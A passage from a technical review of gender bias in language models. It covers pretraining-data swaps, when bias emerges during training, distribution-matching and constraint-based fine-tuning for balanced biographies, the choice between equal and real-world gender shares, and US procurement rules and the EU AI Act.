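The swaps reduced the bias on these pairs but did not remove it. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in Dolma, because the researchers changed less than 1% of the tokens and kept everything else the same. However, the 7B result depends on so few sentences that a single pair changes it by three to six percentage points.

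Nadkarni and colleagues trained each model three times because results varied even when the text was identical. They attribute this variation to noise from splitting the work across many GPUs. They also repeated the training on the original text, which makes the comparison much fairer because of how they chose their test pairs. They had picked pairs on which the model got one version right and the other wrong, and some of those results must have been luck, so the pairs would tend to look less biased on a second run even if nobody had edited the text.

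The remaining bias could come from earlier training text about the same professions, which the swaps left unchanged, or from text that never names the profession. The experiments on facts suggest that both are possible. When the researchers removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always guessing the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either half suppressed learning completely, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents.

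Both edited stretches come from very early in pretraining, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last until the end. It also covers only one type of bias, the association between two genders and a set of occupations. The Pythia experiment has the opposite weakness because it changed the text at the end of training, when no later text could weaken the effect.

### Altering the whole corpus

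With small models, researchers can change the training text from the first step of pretraining. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained models on a corpus of about 100 million words. The models were similar to BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus 59% larger. In a control run, they duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

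The gender-balanced corpus clearly reduced bias, while the control reduced it only a little. Both slowed grammar learning, but with longer training, the model trained on balanced text almost caught up. The result held across four random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a training run.

Trhlik and colleagues also found that deleting toxic sentences reduced bias much more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little, perhaps because it introduced its own biases. In another run, a model randomly changed references to gender and race throughout the corpus. This reduced bias more than the reversed copies did, in line with what Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) found with larger models in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*.

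These results come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the two benchmarks in which Blodgett and colleagues found the most flaws. Controls help because the same flaws affect both runs, but the comparison still relies on a poor measure of stereotyping. It is also uncertain how well such small models represent large ones. Trhlik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the effects of debiasing methods on their small model and on BERT. That figure is based on only a handful of methods and uses the best-matching combination of measures, so it probably overstates how closely the small model matches BERT.

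### When bias appears during pretraining

The timing of an edit matters partly because bias can emerge suddenly during training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten training runs for each of five small Pythia models, up to 410M parameters. Between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, the models both began to learn grammatical gender agreement and shifted suddenly to a strong preference for male words. Bias on CrowS-Pairs rose around the same point, but less sharply. Trhlik and colleagues also saw bias appear early, while grammar continued to improve.

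In the Apple paper *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a much later change in Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model WinoBias sentences in which the grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, and asked it to label the gender of one of the two workers as "male", "female" or "not specified". They then compared the model's probabilities with an ideal answer, which gives the correct option a probability of 1.

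Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence by parts (JSD-P), is related to KL divergence but gives each option a separate score. If the model gives the correct option the probability p, that option's score is

$$\text{JSD-P}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{2}{1+p}+p\log\frac{2p}{1+p}\right]$$

The score is 0 when p = 1 and rises as p falls. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.002 for p = 0.9 and 0.143 for p = 0.3. Patel and colleagues average the scores separately for questions whose answer is "male" and questions whose answer is "female", and measure unfairness as the gap between the two averages.

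The gap was 0.73 at the end of training but only 0.05 at about step 80,000, a little over halfway through. Stopping there would have lowered the model's accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.7%, in exchange for what Patel and colleagues call a 92.5% increase in fairness. The gap of 0.73 is inconsistent with the published formula, under which a single score, and therefore the gap, cannot exceed 0.5. They must have calculated or scaled the results in some other way, so the percentage is safer to use than the raw values.

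Even so, 92.5% is the fall in one gap on one test. It does not mean the model would produce 92.5% fewer stereotyped sentences. The gap can also be small because a model is equally unsure about men and women. After step 80,000, the model became better at giving "male" when that was correct, which created a difference between "male" and "female". Stopping early gives up that improvement without helping the model recognise women. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping works around the bias without really mitigating it, and that it could have unintended effects on other biases.

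The sudden change may also be specific to this measure or this model. The stereotype score that Biderman and colleagues used showed no detectable change around step 80,000. Patel and colleagues repeated their test five times on a single training run, varying only the order of the answer options. *PolyPythias* has no runs at this size, and van der Wal and colleagues found that bias scores varied widely between runs of the smaller models, which they attributed to unreliable tests. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) similarly reports that bias scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60 between training runs with different seeds. A developer therefore could not assume that the best stopping point for one model would suit another.

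### Correcting the text or fine-tuning afterwards

The pronoun experiments are good evidence that training text causes gender bias, but weaker evidence that correcting the text is better than fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues reduced bias by editing the text used in the last 7% of training, after the models had learned their associations from the other 93%. This was in effect a long round of further training, so its success suggests that later correction can work too. Trhlik and colleagues argue for correcting the corpus first because, they say, later methods often only mask bias. But further training on gender-swapped text also lowered bias in their finished models. That text came from a different and much smaller corpus, so the two approaches are hard to compare.

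*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that preferences from pretraining are more persistent than those from fine-tuning. The study tested harmless choices, such as naming a random butterfly, in the 7B version of OLMo 3. A bias is "deep" if the model keeps giving the same answer when the question appears in a different everyday situation, and "shallow" if it doesn't. Deep biases appeared in 9.8% of questions in the base model and 10.8% after supervised fine-tuning, whereas shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 25.0%.

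Vo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give more varied answers. Deep biases fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, so they conclude that deep biases are harder to remove. However, there were fewer deep biases to begin with, and both kinds fell by about 41% to 42% of their starting level. Some deep biases may have become shallow instead of disappearing, which would make deep biases look easier to remove than they are. Rewriting the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation, supports their conclusion more clearly, since it removed about 15% of deep biases and 23% of shallow ones. It is not yet known whether stereotypes about people behave like preferences for butterflies.

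The computing time that pretraining requires is a stronger argument for fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues report that Pythia-6.9B took 33,500 GPU-hours to train, and repeating the last 7% of that training would take about 2,300. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, was trained on about 15 trillion. At the same speed, training a model of Pythia-6.9B's size on that much text would take roughly 1.7 million GPU-hours. Trhlik and colleagues need only about 30 hours per experiment, compared with over 500 for BERT, so small models are useful for deciding which edits to try.

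A developer who already plans to pretrain a model pays extra only for editing the text. Retraining a model to fix a bias discovered later, or to meet different users' standards of fairness, is expensive. Wholesale edits can also make the text inaccurate, since replacing every "he" with "she" misdescribes real men. The effect of these edits is also hard to control. In Pythia-6.9B, the swap pushed the stereotype score past the neutral point. With fine-tuning, developers can instead measure the model's output during training and steer it towards a stated target.

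## A constraint on the share of outputs: balancing generated biographies

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) formally defines a fairness target for generated text and tests it on biographies. The researchers fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies, but only 7.4% of the biographies it then generated were about women. An earlier count found that 18.6% of biographies on English Wikipedia were about women, so the model may have exaggerated the imbalance, although the two figures were counted differently. The researchers set a target of 50% and reached about 36%.

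### Why a reward for each text cannot ask for half

Reinforcement learning scores one text at a time. Suppose a biography of a woman earns the reward $r_w$ and any other biography earns $r_m$. If women make up a share s of the output, the average reward is

$$s\,r_w+(1-s)\,r_m$$

This is a straight line in s, so it peaks at either 0% or 100% women, unless the two rewards are equal, in which case every share is equally good. No pair of rewards makes 50% the single best result. A rule for individual texts can't set a 50% share either, since a single biography can't be half about women. Requiring every biography to be about a woman would only create the opposite bias, as Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) point out in a blog post about the work.

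Khalifa and colleagues therefore distinguish pointwise constraints, which every output must meet, from distributional constraints, which apply to the outputs as a group, and their method handles both. "Every biography is about a scientist" is pointwise, and "half of all biographies are about women" is distributional.

### The closest distribution that meets the target

Let a(x) be the probability that the original model gives to a text x, and let φ(x) be 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 if it isn't. The constraint is that φ(x) must average 0.5 over the new model's output. Very different models could satisfy it, including one that only ever writes two sentences, one about a woman and one about a man. Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution that stays closest to the original model:

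$$p=\arg\min_{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_{x\sim c}[\phi_i(x)]=\bar\mu_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ has its own target $\bar\mu_i$. A target of 1 for a yes/no feature gives a pointwise constraint. The problem has exactly one solution, which for distributional constraints normally has the form

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,a(x)\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)\Bigr)$$

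where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and each $\lambda_i$ is a number that brings its feature to the target. A pointwise constraint pushes its λ towards infinity, which amounts to throwing away every text that fails the test.

In the biography case there is one feature and one λ. The formula multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by exp(λ) and leaves the others alone until the rescaling. For the two groups to come out equal, 0.074 × exp(λ) must equal 0.926. So exp(λ) is about 12.5 and λ is about 2.53. After rescaling, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before, and each of the others is 0.54 times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is

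$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.074}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.926}\approx 0.65$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The multiplier depends only on gender, so any two biographies of women keep their relative probabilities. If the original model was three times as likely to produce a certain biography of an actress as a certain biography of a chemist, it still is. This is also why the solution is the cheapest one. The total KL divergence splits into a part for the gender shares and a part for the text within each gender:

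$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{shares})+\sum_{g}c(g)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(c(x\mid g)\,\|\,a(x\mid g)\bigr)$$

The target fixes the first part at 0.65. The second part is zero if the text within each gender stays the same, and changing that text increases the total without helping to meet the target. This preserves the quality of the writing, but also any stereotypes in how the model writes about women.

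The formula also qualifies the claim that rewards can't express a share. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove that maximising a reward r(x) minus β times the KL divergence from the original model leads to a distribution proportional to a(x)exp(r(x)/β). With a reward of 1 for women and 0 otherwise, setting β to about 0.40 would give the same 50/50 solution as the constraint. But a developer would have to know to use 0.40, because neither the reward nor the penalty specifies 50%, and a different starting share would need a different β. The constraint provides a way to calculate the right value.

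### Estimating λ and training the model

With several overlapping features, such as "woman" and "scientist", simple arithmetic no longer gives the λ values. Khalifa and colleagues estimate them from samples:

1. They generate about 20,000 texts with the original model.
2. They give each text $x_j$ a weight $w_j=\exp(\lambda\cdot\phi(x_j))$.
3. They calculate the weighted average of the features, $\hat\mu(\lambda)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi(x_j)\,/\sum_j w_j$.
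4. They adjust λ by gradient descent until these averages are close to the targets.

In a sample of 1,000 biographies with 74 about women, a λ of 2.53 makes those 74 count as much as the other 926. Adjusting λ takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate new biographies.

The resulting formula can compare finished texts but can't write one. A language model picks one token at a time, whereas φ(x) is known only at the end. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a new model, $\pi_\theta$, to imitate p. They draw texts from a sampling model q, which at first is the original model, and update the parameters after each text:

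$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{a(x)\exp(\lambda\cdot\phi(x))}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$$

The last term makes the text x more probable, as in supervised fine-tuning, and α sets the size of the step. The fraction is the weight given to x. While q is still the original model, a biography of a woman has 12.5 times the weight of any other text. Whenever the new model gets closer to p than q is, it replaces q. If q matched p exactly, every text would have the same weight, and the procedure would become ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set of examples.

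### What the training achieved

The table shows the share of generated biographies with each feature. In the last four experiments, the researchers required every biography to be about one field and half to be about women.

| Experiment | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four fields at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
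| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sport | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Gender and sport | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sport | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Gender and art | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Gender and business | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Gender and science | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
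| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

The paper's running text gives 35.6% for the gender experiment instead of 36.7%. Every feature moved towards its target, but the rare ones fell furthest short. Science, which started at 1% to 2%, fell short of its target by 20 percentage points in one experiment and 25 in the other.

The distribution-matching method could be compared with reward-based training only on pointwise constraints. When the goal was very positive text, one reward method produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. With a simpler reward and a KL penalty, two sentences made up about 80% of the samples. The distribution-matching method scored slightly lower on average but kept its output varied.

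### Why it stopped at 36%

Part of the gap probably comes from a setting in the search for λ. Khalifa and colleagues stopped the search when the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single feature means within ten percentage points of the target. A search that starts at 7.4% and works upwards would stop soon after passing 40%. The model may therefore have been trained to match a distribution with about 40% women, in which case it was off by only three or four points.

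Korbak and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same tolerance, and their results fit this explanation. On a constraint score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the original training method got 0.80 and an improved one got 0.81. If these scores are fractions of the 50% target, about 40% of each model's biographies were of women. A tighter tolerance would have had very little downside.

In the four-field experiment, the tolerance accounts for at most 10 of the 20 points missing for science, so the training itself fell short in that field.

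Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model can't fully satisfy some constraints without moving far from where it started. To test this, they generated a million texts with GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and used most of them for ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2. These texts were samples from the ideal distribution, so they needed no reweighting. Yet at the point in training when the model best predicted held-out texts, only 56% of its outputs contained the word. Further training raised the figure, but by then the model was memorising its examples.

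This may not carry over well to gender. "Amazing" can turn up anywhere in a text, so the model has to keep steering towards it, whereas the name at the start of a biography often settles the person's gender. The model might also have learned more before it began to memorise if it had been trained on more than 4,600 examples.

Noise in training is another possible explanation. The original update makes every sampled text more probable, some more than others, and reaches the right balance only on average over many samples. Korbak and colleagues subtract a baseline from the weight, so that a text the model already produces as often as it should has no effect, and one it produces too often becomes less probable. The baseline made training steadier and brought the models closer to the ideal distribution in most tests, but the gender score barely changed.

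*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) instead changed the measure of distance that training minimises. In the experiment that combined women with science, all three alternatives did better than the original. The best was the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped, which heavily penalises any text that is too improbable under p. It seemed to make the output less varied, because a model trained this way tends to keep to a narrower range of texts that avoid the penalty.

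Go and colleagues also tried a constraint on religion, using a classifier that rates how favourably a text portrays a group. GPT-2's texts about Muslims scored 0.385 on average, compared with 0.568 for texts about Christians. They set 0.568 as the target for texts about Muslims, and training closed a little over a third of the gap.

### What an overall balance can hide

Even a perfect solution would leave most professions unbalanced. Because every biography of a woman gets the same multiplier, the odds that a biography is about a woman rise by a factor of 12.5 within every profession and after every opening phrase. Suppose the original model made 1% of footballers and 40% of singers women. In the perfect solution, these shares become about 11% and 89%, even though half of all the biographies are about women. Similarly, the OLMo Instruct model's biographies were close to balance on average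 but still mostly about men in construction.

The same mathematics could be used to require gender balance within a profession. A feature could be +1 for a female footballer, −1 for a male footballer and 0 for everyone else, with a target average of zero. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test this. Their combined constraints balance one profession at a time by making the model write only about that profession.

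The detector behind φ is another weak point. It measures the proportion of female pronouns in a text, but the generated biographies were only about 40 tokens long, and some contain no pronouns. If these count as "not about a woman", which seems likely, a model that met the target exactly would write about more women than men. The detector can also misclassify texts with inconsistent gender cues, such as a generated biography that introduces Ashaun "Tom" Hicks as an American actress and beauty pageant contestant, then continues with "he".

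This scheme omits people who are neither men nor women, so a model could meet the target without ever mentioning one. A third category would be easy to add to the formula but harder to detect from pronouns, since "they" usually refers to several people.

### Constraints for each prompt

GPT-2 wrote its biographies without a user's request, but a chatbot answers prompts, so the balance across all its outputs depends on what people ask. Go and colleagues extend the mathematics to give each prompt its own target distribution. They apply this to summaries and code, but not to fairness.

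Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, state a requirement for every prompt x from the start:

$$E_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\,[C(x,y)]\ge\delta$$

C is a checker that returns 1 if the response y is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, and δ is the lowest acceptable pass rate. Their method deals directly with the problem that the checker can judge only finished text. A smaller auxiliary model learns to estimate R, the probability that a partly written response will pass once it is complete. For δ = 1, the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraint then has a simple form for each token $y_i$:

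$$q(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\ \propto\ p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\;R(x,y_{\le i})$$

Tokens likely to lead to an unacceptable response become less probable. Fine-tuning adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the model and q to the usual loss, and the auxiliary model updates its estimates as the model changes. The stated goal is a constraint, but training only applies a penalty, so the model settles somewhere between its usual behaviour and q.

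Meng and colleagues tested this only on toxic language. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, the constraint lowered the share of toxic continuations from Llama-7B from 23.0% to 14.2%, although δ = 1 formally allows none. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 15.2%, and removing toxic examples from the fine-tuning data lowered it only to 21.9%. With the constraint, Llama-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 35.1% to 33.9%. For Falcon-7B, the constraint lowered the toxic share from 14.0% to 7.3%, compared with 9.8% for reinforcement learning.

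The version that produced these figures also penalised changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Without this penalty, Llama-7B's toxicity fell slightly further, to 13.6%, but its MMLU accuracy dropped to 30.4%.

A developer could apply the same inequality to gender by requiring that, for each prompt, at least half of the generated biographies be about women and at least half about men. But this would also apply to a request for a biography of Nelson Mandela, so someone would have to decide which prompts leave the gender open.

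In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) again constrain the share of outputs, with a separate target for each of 39 occupations in Britain and the United States. They used four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 and are much larger than GPT-2, but small compared with the leading chatbots of 2026.

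The method makes the choice of gender explicit by having the model first generate a special token that stands for a man or a woman. One part of the training loss is the KL divergence between the target shares and the probabilities of these tokens. The other part rewards text that agrees with the chosen token. Deciding the gender at the start avoids the problem of a feature that is known only once the text is complete.

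This worked well for short answers. Before training, the models missed the 50/50 target by an average of 25 to 36 percentage points per occupation, and afterward they missed it by 5 to 10. Plain supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples did about as well, missing by 5 to 9 points and beating the new method in four of the eight comparisons. So the much larger gap in GPT-2 does not seem unavoidable in language models. DPO on the same data missed by 50 points every time, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as the model settling on a single gender.

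The improvement disappeared when the models wrote stories about a day in the life of someone in each occupation. They missed the 50/50 target by 32 to 38 points before training and 31 to 38 afterwards, and none of the other methods did much better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models' existing associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer text. This is a serious limitation for biographies, which are more like these stories than the short answers.

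## Choosing the target: equal shares or real-world shares

The biography experiments aimed for 50% women, but a developer could instead aim for women's actual share of each profession. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as any departure from a distribution the developer chooses. They fine-tune models towards either an even gender split in every profession or the split in US labour statistics.

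### Reading a gender split from templates

Shrestha and Srinivasan chose 225 professions that each had at least 50,000 US workers in 2024. Women make up at most 30% of the workforce in 90 of them, at least 70% in another 90, and between 45% and 55% in the remaining 45. The researchers put each profession into six sentence templates, such as "My brother works as a plumber", and varied the gendered word using 11 pairs like "he" and "she" or "brother" and "sister".

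Three of their models belong to the BERT family, which fills in missing words. For these, the researchers hide the gendered word a and record the probability that the model gives it. A model may favour male words in any sentence, so they divide this by the probability of the same word when the profession is hidden too. The logarithm of that ratio is the association score S. Adding up the ratios over all templates t and all words $G_g$ for a gender g, then rescaling, gives the model's gender split for profession r:

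$$p_r(g)=\frac{\sum_t\sum_{a\in G_g}e^{S_{a,r,t}}}{\sum_{g'}\sum_t\sum_{a\in G_{g'}}e^{S_{a,r,t}}}$$

This split can differ widely from what the model would write. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 20% and "he" 30% in a sentence about a dental assistant, and 10% and 60% when the profession is hidden. The ratios are 2 for "she" and 0.5 for "he", so the formula gives 80% women, although the model would still fill the blank with "he" more often.

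### One profession under both targets

The researchers average over the two genders, so the bias for a profession is half the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_r\,\|\,p_r)$ between the target split $q_r$ and the model's split $p_r$. In the labour statistics, 92% of dental assistants are women. The table shows the bias of three possible models under each target.

| Women's share in the model | Bias if the target is 50% | Bias if the target is 92% |
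|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.207 |
| 70% | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 92% | 0.306 | 0 |

A model that gives 92% women is perfectly fair if the target is the real-world share, but badly biased if the target is equal shares. The model at 70% is biased by both standards. Training it toward equal shares would lower its share of women, while training it toward the real-world share would raise it.

### The weighted adaptive loss

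For the 50/50 target, the training loss is the average bias over all professions. When the target is the labour statistics, some professions start much further from it than others. In BERT-base, the average bias on the professions used for tuning the method was 0.232 for male-dominated professions and 0.038 for female-dominated ones. A plain average would therefore mostly reflect the male-dominated group.

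Shrestha and Srinivasan therefore train on small batches from one group c at a time, and divide each batch's loss $L_c$ by a running average $\mu_c$ of that group's recent losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_c\,\frac{L_c}{\mu_c+\alpha_c},\qquad \mu_c\leftarrow\beta\mu_c+(1-\beta)L_c$$

A loss equal to its group's average then counts for about 1, whether that average is 0.232 or 0.038. The setting β controls how slowly the average changes.

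The other two terms probably have little effect. The constant α is at most 0.00001, far smaller than the averages it adjusts. The weight λ is meant to slow down groups whose results fluctuate, but its formula sets a minimum of 0.8 for the groups furthest from the target and 1.0 for the rest. λ can rise above its minimum only if the average bias exceeds 0.8, and the highest group average in the paper is 0.27.

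Compared with the plain average, the adaptive loss reduced overall bias by about 2.5 percentage points more in two of the three BERT models and slightly less in the third. It helped most with gender-balanced professions in BERT-large, where the reduction rose from 45% to 67%. It also harmed the models' general language ability more, so the researchers added the ordinary fill-in-the-blank loss as a second objective.

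### Results for BERT and Llama

The researchers tested the models on 45 professions and three templates they had kept out of training. The last column shows how much worse each model became at predicting Wikipedia text, measured by the rise in loss for the BERT models and the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) for the Llama models. The BERT results for the labour statistics include the second objective.

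| Model | Target | Bias before | Reduction | Worse at predicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 50/50 | 0.032 | 99.6% | 6.0% |
| | Labour statistics | 0.107 | 59.8% | 4.7% |
| BERT-base | 50/50 | 0.096 | 99.5% | 2.4% |
| | Labour statistics | 0.136 | 66.9% | 7.1% |
| BERT-large | 50/50 | 0.076 | 99.4% | 11.8% |
| | Labour statistics | 0.076 | 64.6% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50/50 | 0.0004 | Not trained | – |
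| | Labour statistics | 0.123 | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50/50 | 0.0008 | Not trained | – |
| | Labour statistics | 0.118 | 56.7% | 1.3% |

The 50/50 target is probably easier because it is the same for every profession. A model can learn to ignore the profession and will then do well on professions it has never trained on. To match the labour statistics, it has to infer the share of women in unfamiliar professions from other things it has learned about them.

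Scores on other tasks hardly changed. The Llama models' accuracy on MMLU stayed at 60% and 66%, and the BERT models did as well as before on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. But the GLUE result is weak evidence, because models train on each GLUE task before the test, which may repair or hide damage. An earlier debiasing method, AttenD, also preserved GLUE scores, yet in this study it raised BERT-base's loss on Wikipedia text from 0.44 to 10.8.

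### Why Llama looks unbiased

Shrestha and Srinivasan conclude that Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters show no bias under the 50/50 target. This conflicts with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who asked one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, for short answers about people in various occupations. Its answers differed from a 50/50 split by 34 to 36 percentage points per occupation, but from the real British and American shares by only 13 to 15.

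The method of measurement probably explains the difference. Llama does not fill in blanks, so Shrestha and Srinivasan compare the loss on whole sentences and use $e^{-\text{loss}}$ in place of $e^{S}$. If the loss is an average over tokens, as is standard, this pulls every result towards 50/50. Suppose a model assigns an eight-token sentence ten times the probability with "she" as with "he", which corresponds to 91% women. Averaging over the eight tokens reduces the ratio to the eighth root of 10, or 1.33, which gives 57% women.

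The reported scores fit this explanation. Under the 50/50 target, all five Llama and Qwen models scored between 0.0004 and 0.002, so their splits were typically within two to five points of even. Measured against the labour statistics, their bias scores were also nearly identical, at 0.116 to 0.123. A model that gave 50/50 for every profession would score about the same, so this second set of scores reflects the US labour market more than the models.

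This could also make the training overshoot. To reach 92% women on such a scale, an eight-token sentence would need to be about 300 million times as probable with "she" as with "he". A Llama model that matched the labour statistics by this measure would almost never write about a male dental assistant, even though 8% of real ones are men. Shrestha and Srinivasan left tests on freely written text to future work, so whether the training overshot is unknown.

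### Arguments over the right share

Shrestha and Srinivasan argue that models should match real-world shares in some applications. They say a model that departs from reality can mislead people, and that matching real distributions should reduce false statements and help with fact-checking. They also point to medicine, where risks differ by age and sex. They don't recommend this target everywhere, since real-world shares often reflect systemic inequality, and they want developers to justify the choice case by case.

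The argument works best for questions of fact. If a user asks what share of US construction and extraction workers are women, the right answer is about 4%. But a story about a woman who lays bricks contains no factual error, and a model can give the correct percentage while writing as many stories about female bricklayers as male ones. The study also gives little evidence that its training made models more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, one Llama model's score rose by about 0.01 and the other's fell by about the same amount.

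Other researchers compare models with labour statistics without wanting the models to match them. Gadhia and colleagues call the US figures a reference point rather than a target, and note that gender shares in occupations may vary substantially between countries. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of the people that language models invent for 41 occupations, adds that matching real-world shares can make existing inequities look natural.

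The case for equal shares rests on the idea that portrayals affect what people think is normal. *Generating the Modal Worker* cites an earlier finding that Google Image Search under-represented women in occupations and exaggerated stereotypes, and that this shaped users' perceptions of who works in which field. Jiang and colleagues give educational texts as an example where someone may want all genders to appear equally. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) also argues that developers should correct occupational disparities in what models do. However, it tests how well models interpret pronouns, so its argument supports equal accuracy more directly than equal numbers of characters.

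Equal shares are harder to defend when the groups differ greatly in size. In their experiments on race, Jiang and colleagues gave each of five US census categories a target of 20%, including Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who are well under 1% of the population. Merging or splitting categories would change every group's "equal" share. The problem is much smaller with two genders of roughly equal size, but it returns if a developer adds a third.

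Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the target. Their system works with image generators and accepts equal shares, a country's statistics or the user's own figures. A language model looks up any statistics, cites its sources and rewrites the prompt into versions such as "a doctor with dark skin", in the chosen proportions. The system then measures the skin tones in the images. Nizam and Davis argue that people reasonably disagree about fairness, so the target should be explicit and open to challenge. They acknowledge that a user may choose a biased target.

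Most users will never set a target, though, so someone still has to choose the default. Nizam and Davis combined the first two positions, using global statistics where they could find them and equal shares of skin tones elsewhere.

Chatbot users also cannot reach the target simply by writing it into the prompt. When Jiang and colleagues tried this, the average error across their tests of gender, race and sentiment rose in all four models. A model answers each prompt without access to its answers to the others, so to match the target it would have to choose at random with the right probabilities. Nizam and Davis avoid this problem by fixing the number of images for each group in advance.

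A developer could also have the model leave gender unstated. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) comes closest to this position, as it treats the rare use of "they" for workers as a fault in the 22 models it tested. None of the models used newer pronouns such as "xe" for a worker unless the prompt contained them. Neutral wording avoids guessing a gender the user never specified, and it does not exclude people who are neither men nor women. It works well in a job description or a short answer, but it is awkward in a long story and often impossible in languages such as Italian, where the grammar marks gender. Readers may also imagine a man when a plumber's gender is left unstated.

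### US procurement rules and the EU AI Act

In the United States, the choice of target can affect whether a developer can sell to the government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

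The order criticizes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", citing an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the US Founding Fathers. It sets no correct share for prompts that leave gender open. Training towards a 50/50 gender split seems more likely to draw this criticism than training towards labour statistics, although both deliberately change representation. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a published target may be safer than a hidden one.

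The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for basic documents about the model and a way to report violations, and may also ask for bias test results. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

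The order was still in effect in late 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, was less strict. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's new clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have models answer factual questions accurately, and the government may test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

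Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to examine their training data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to correct any they find. It sets no target shares, and a chatbot that writes stories would not normally count as high-risk.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

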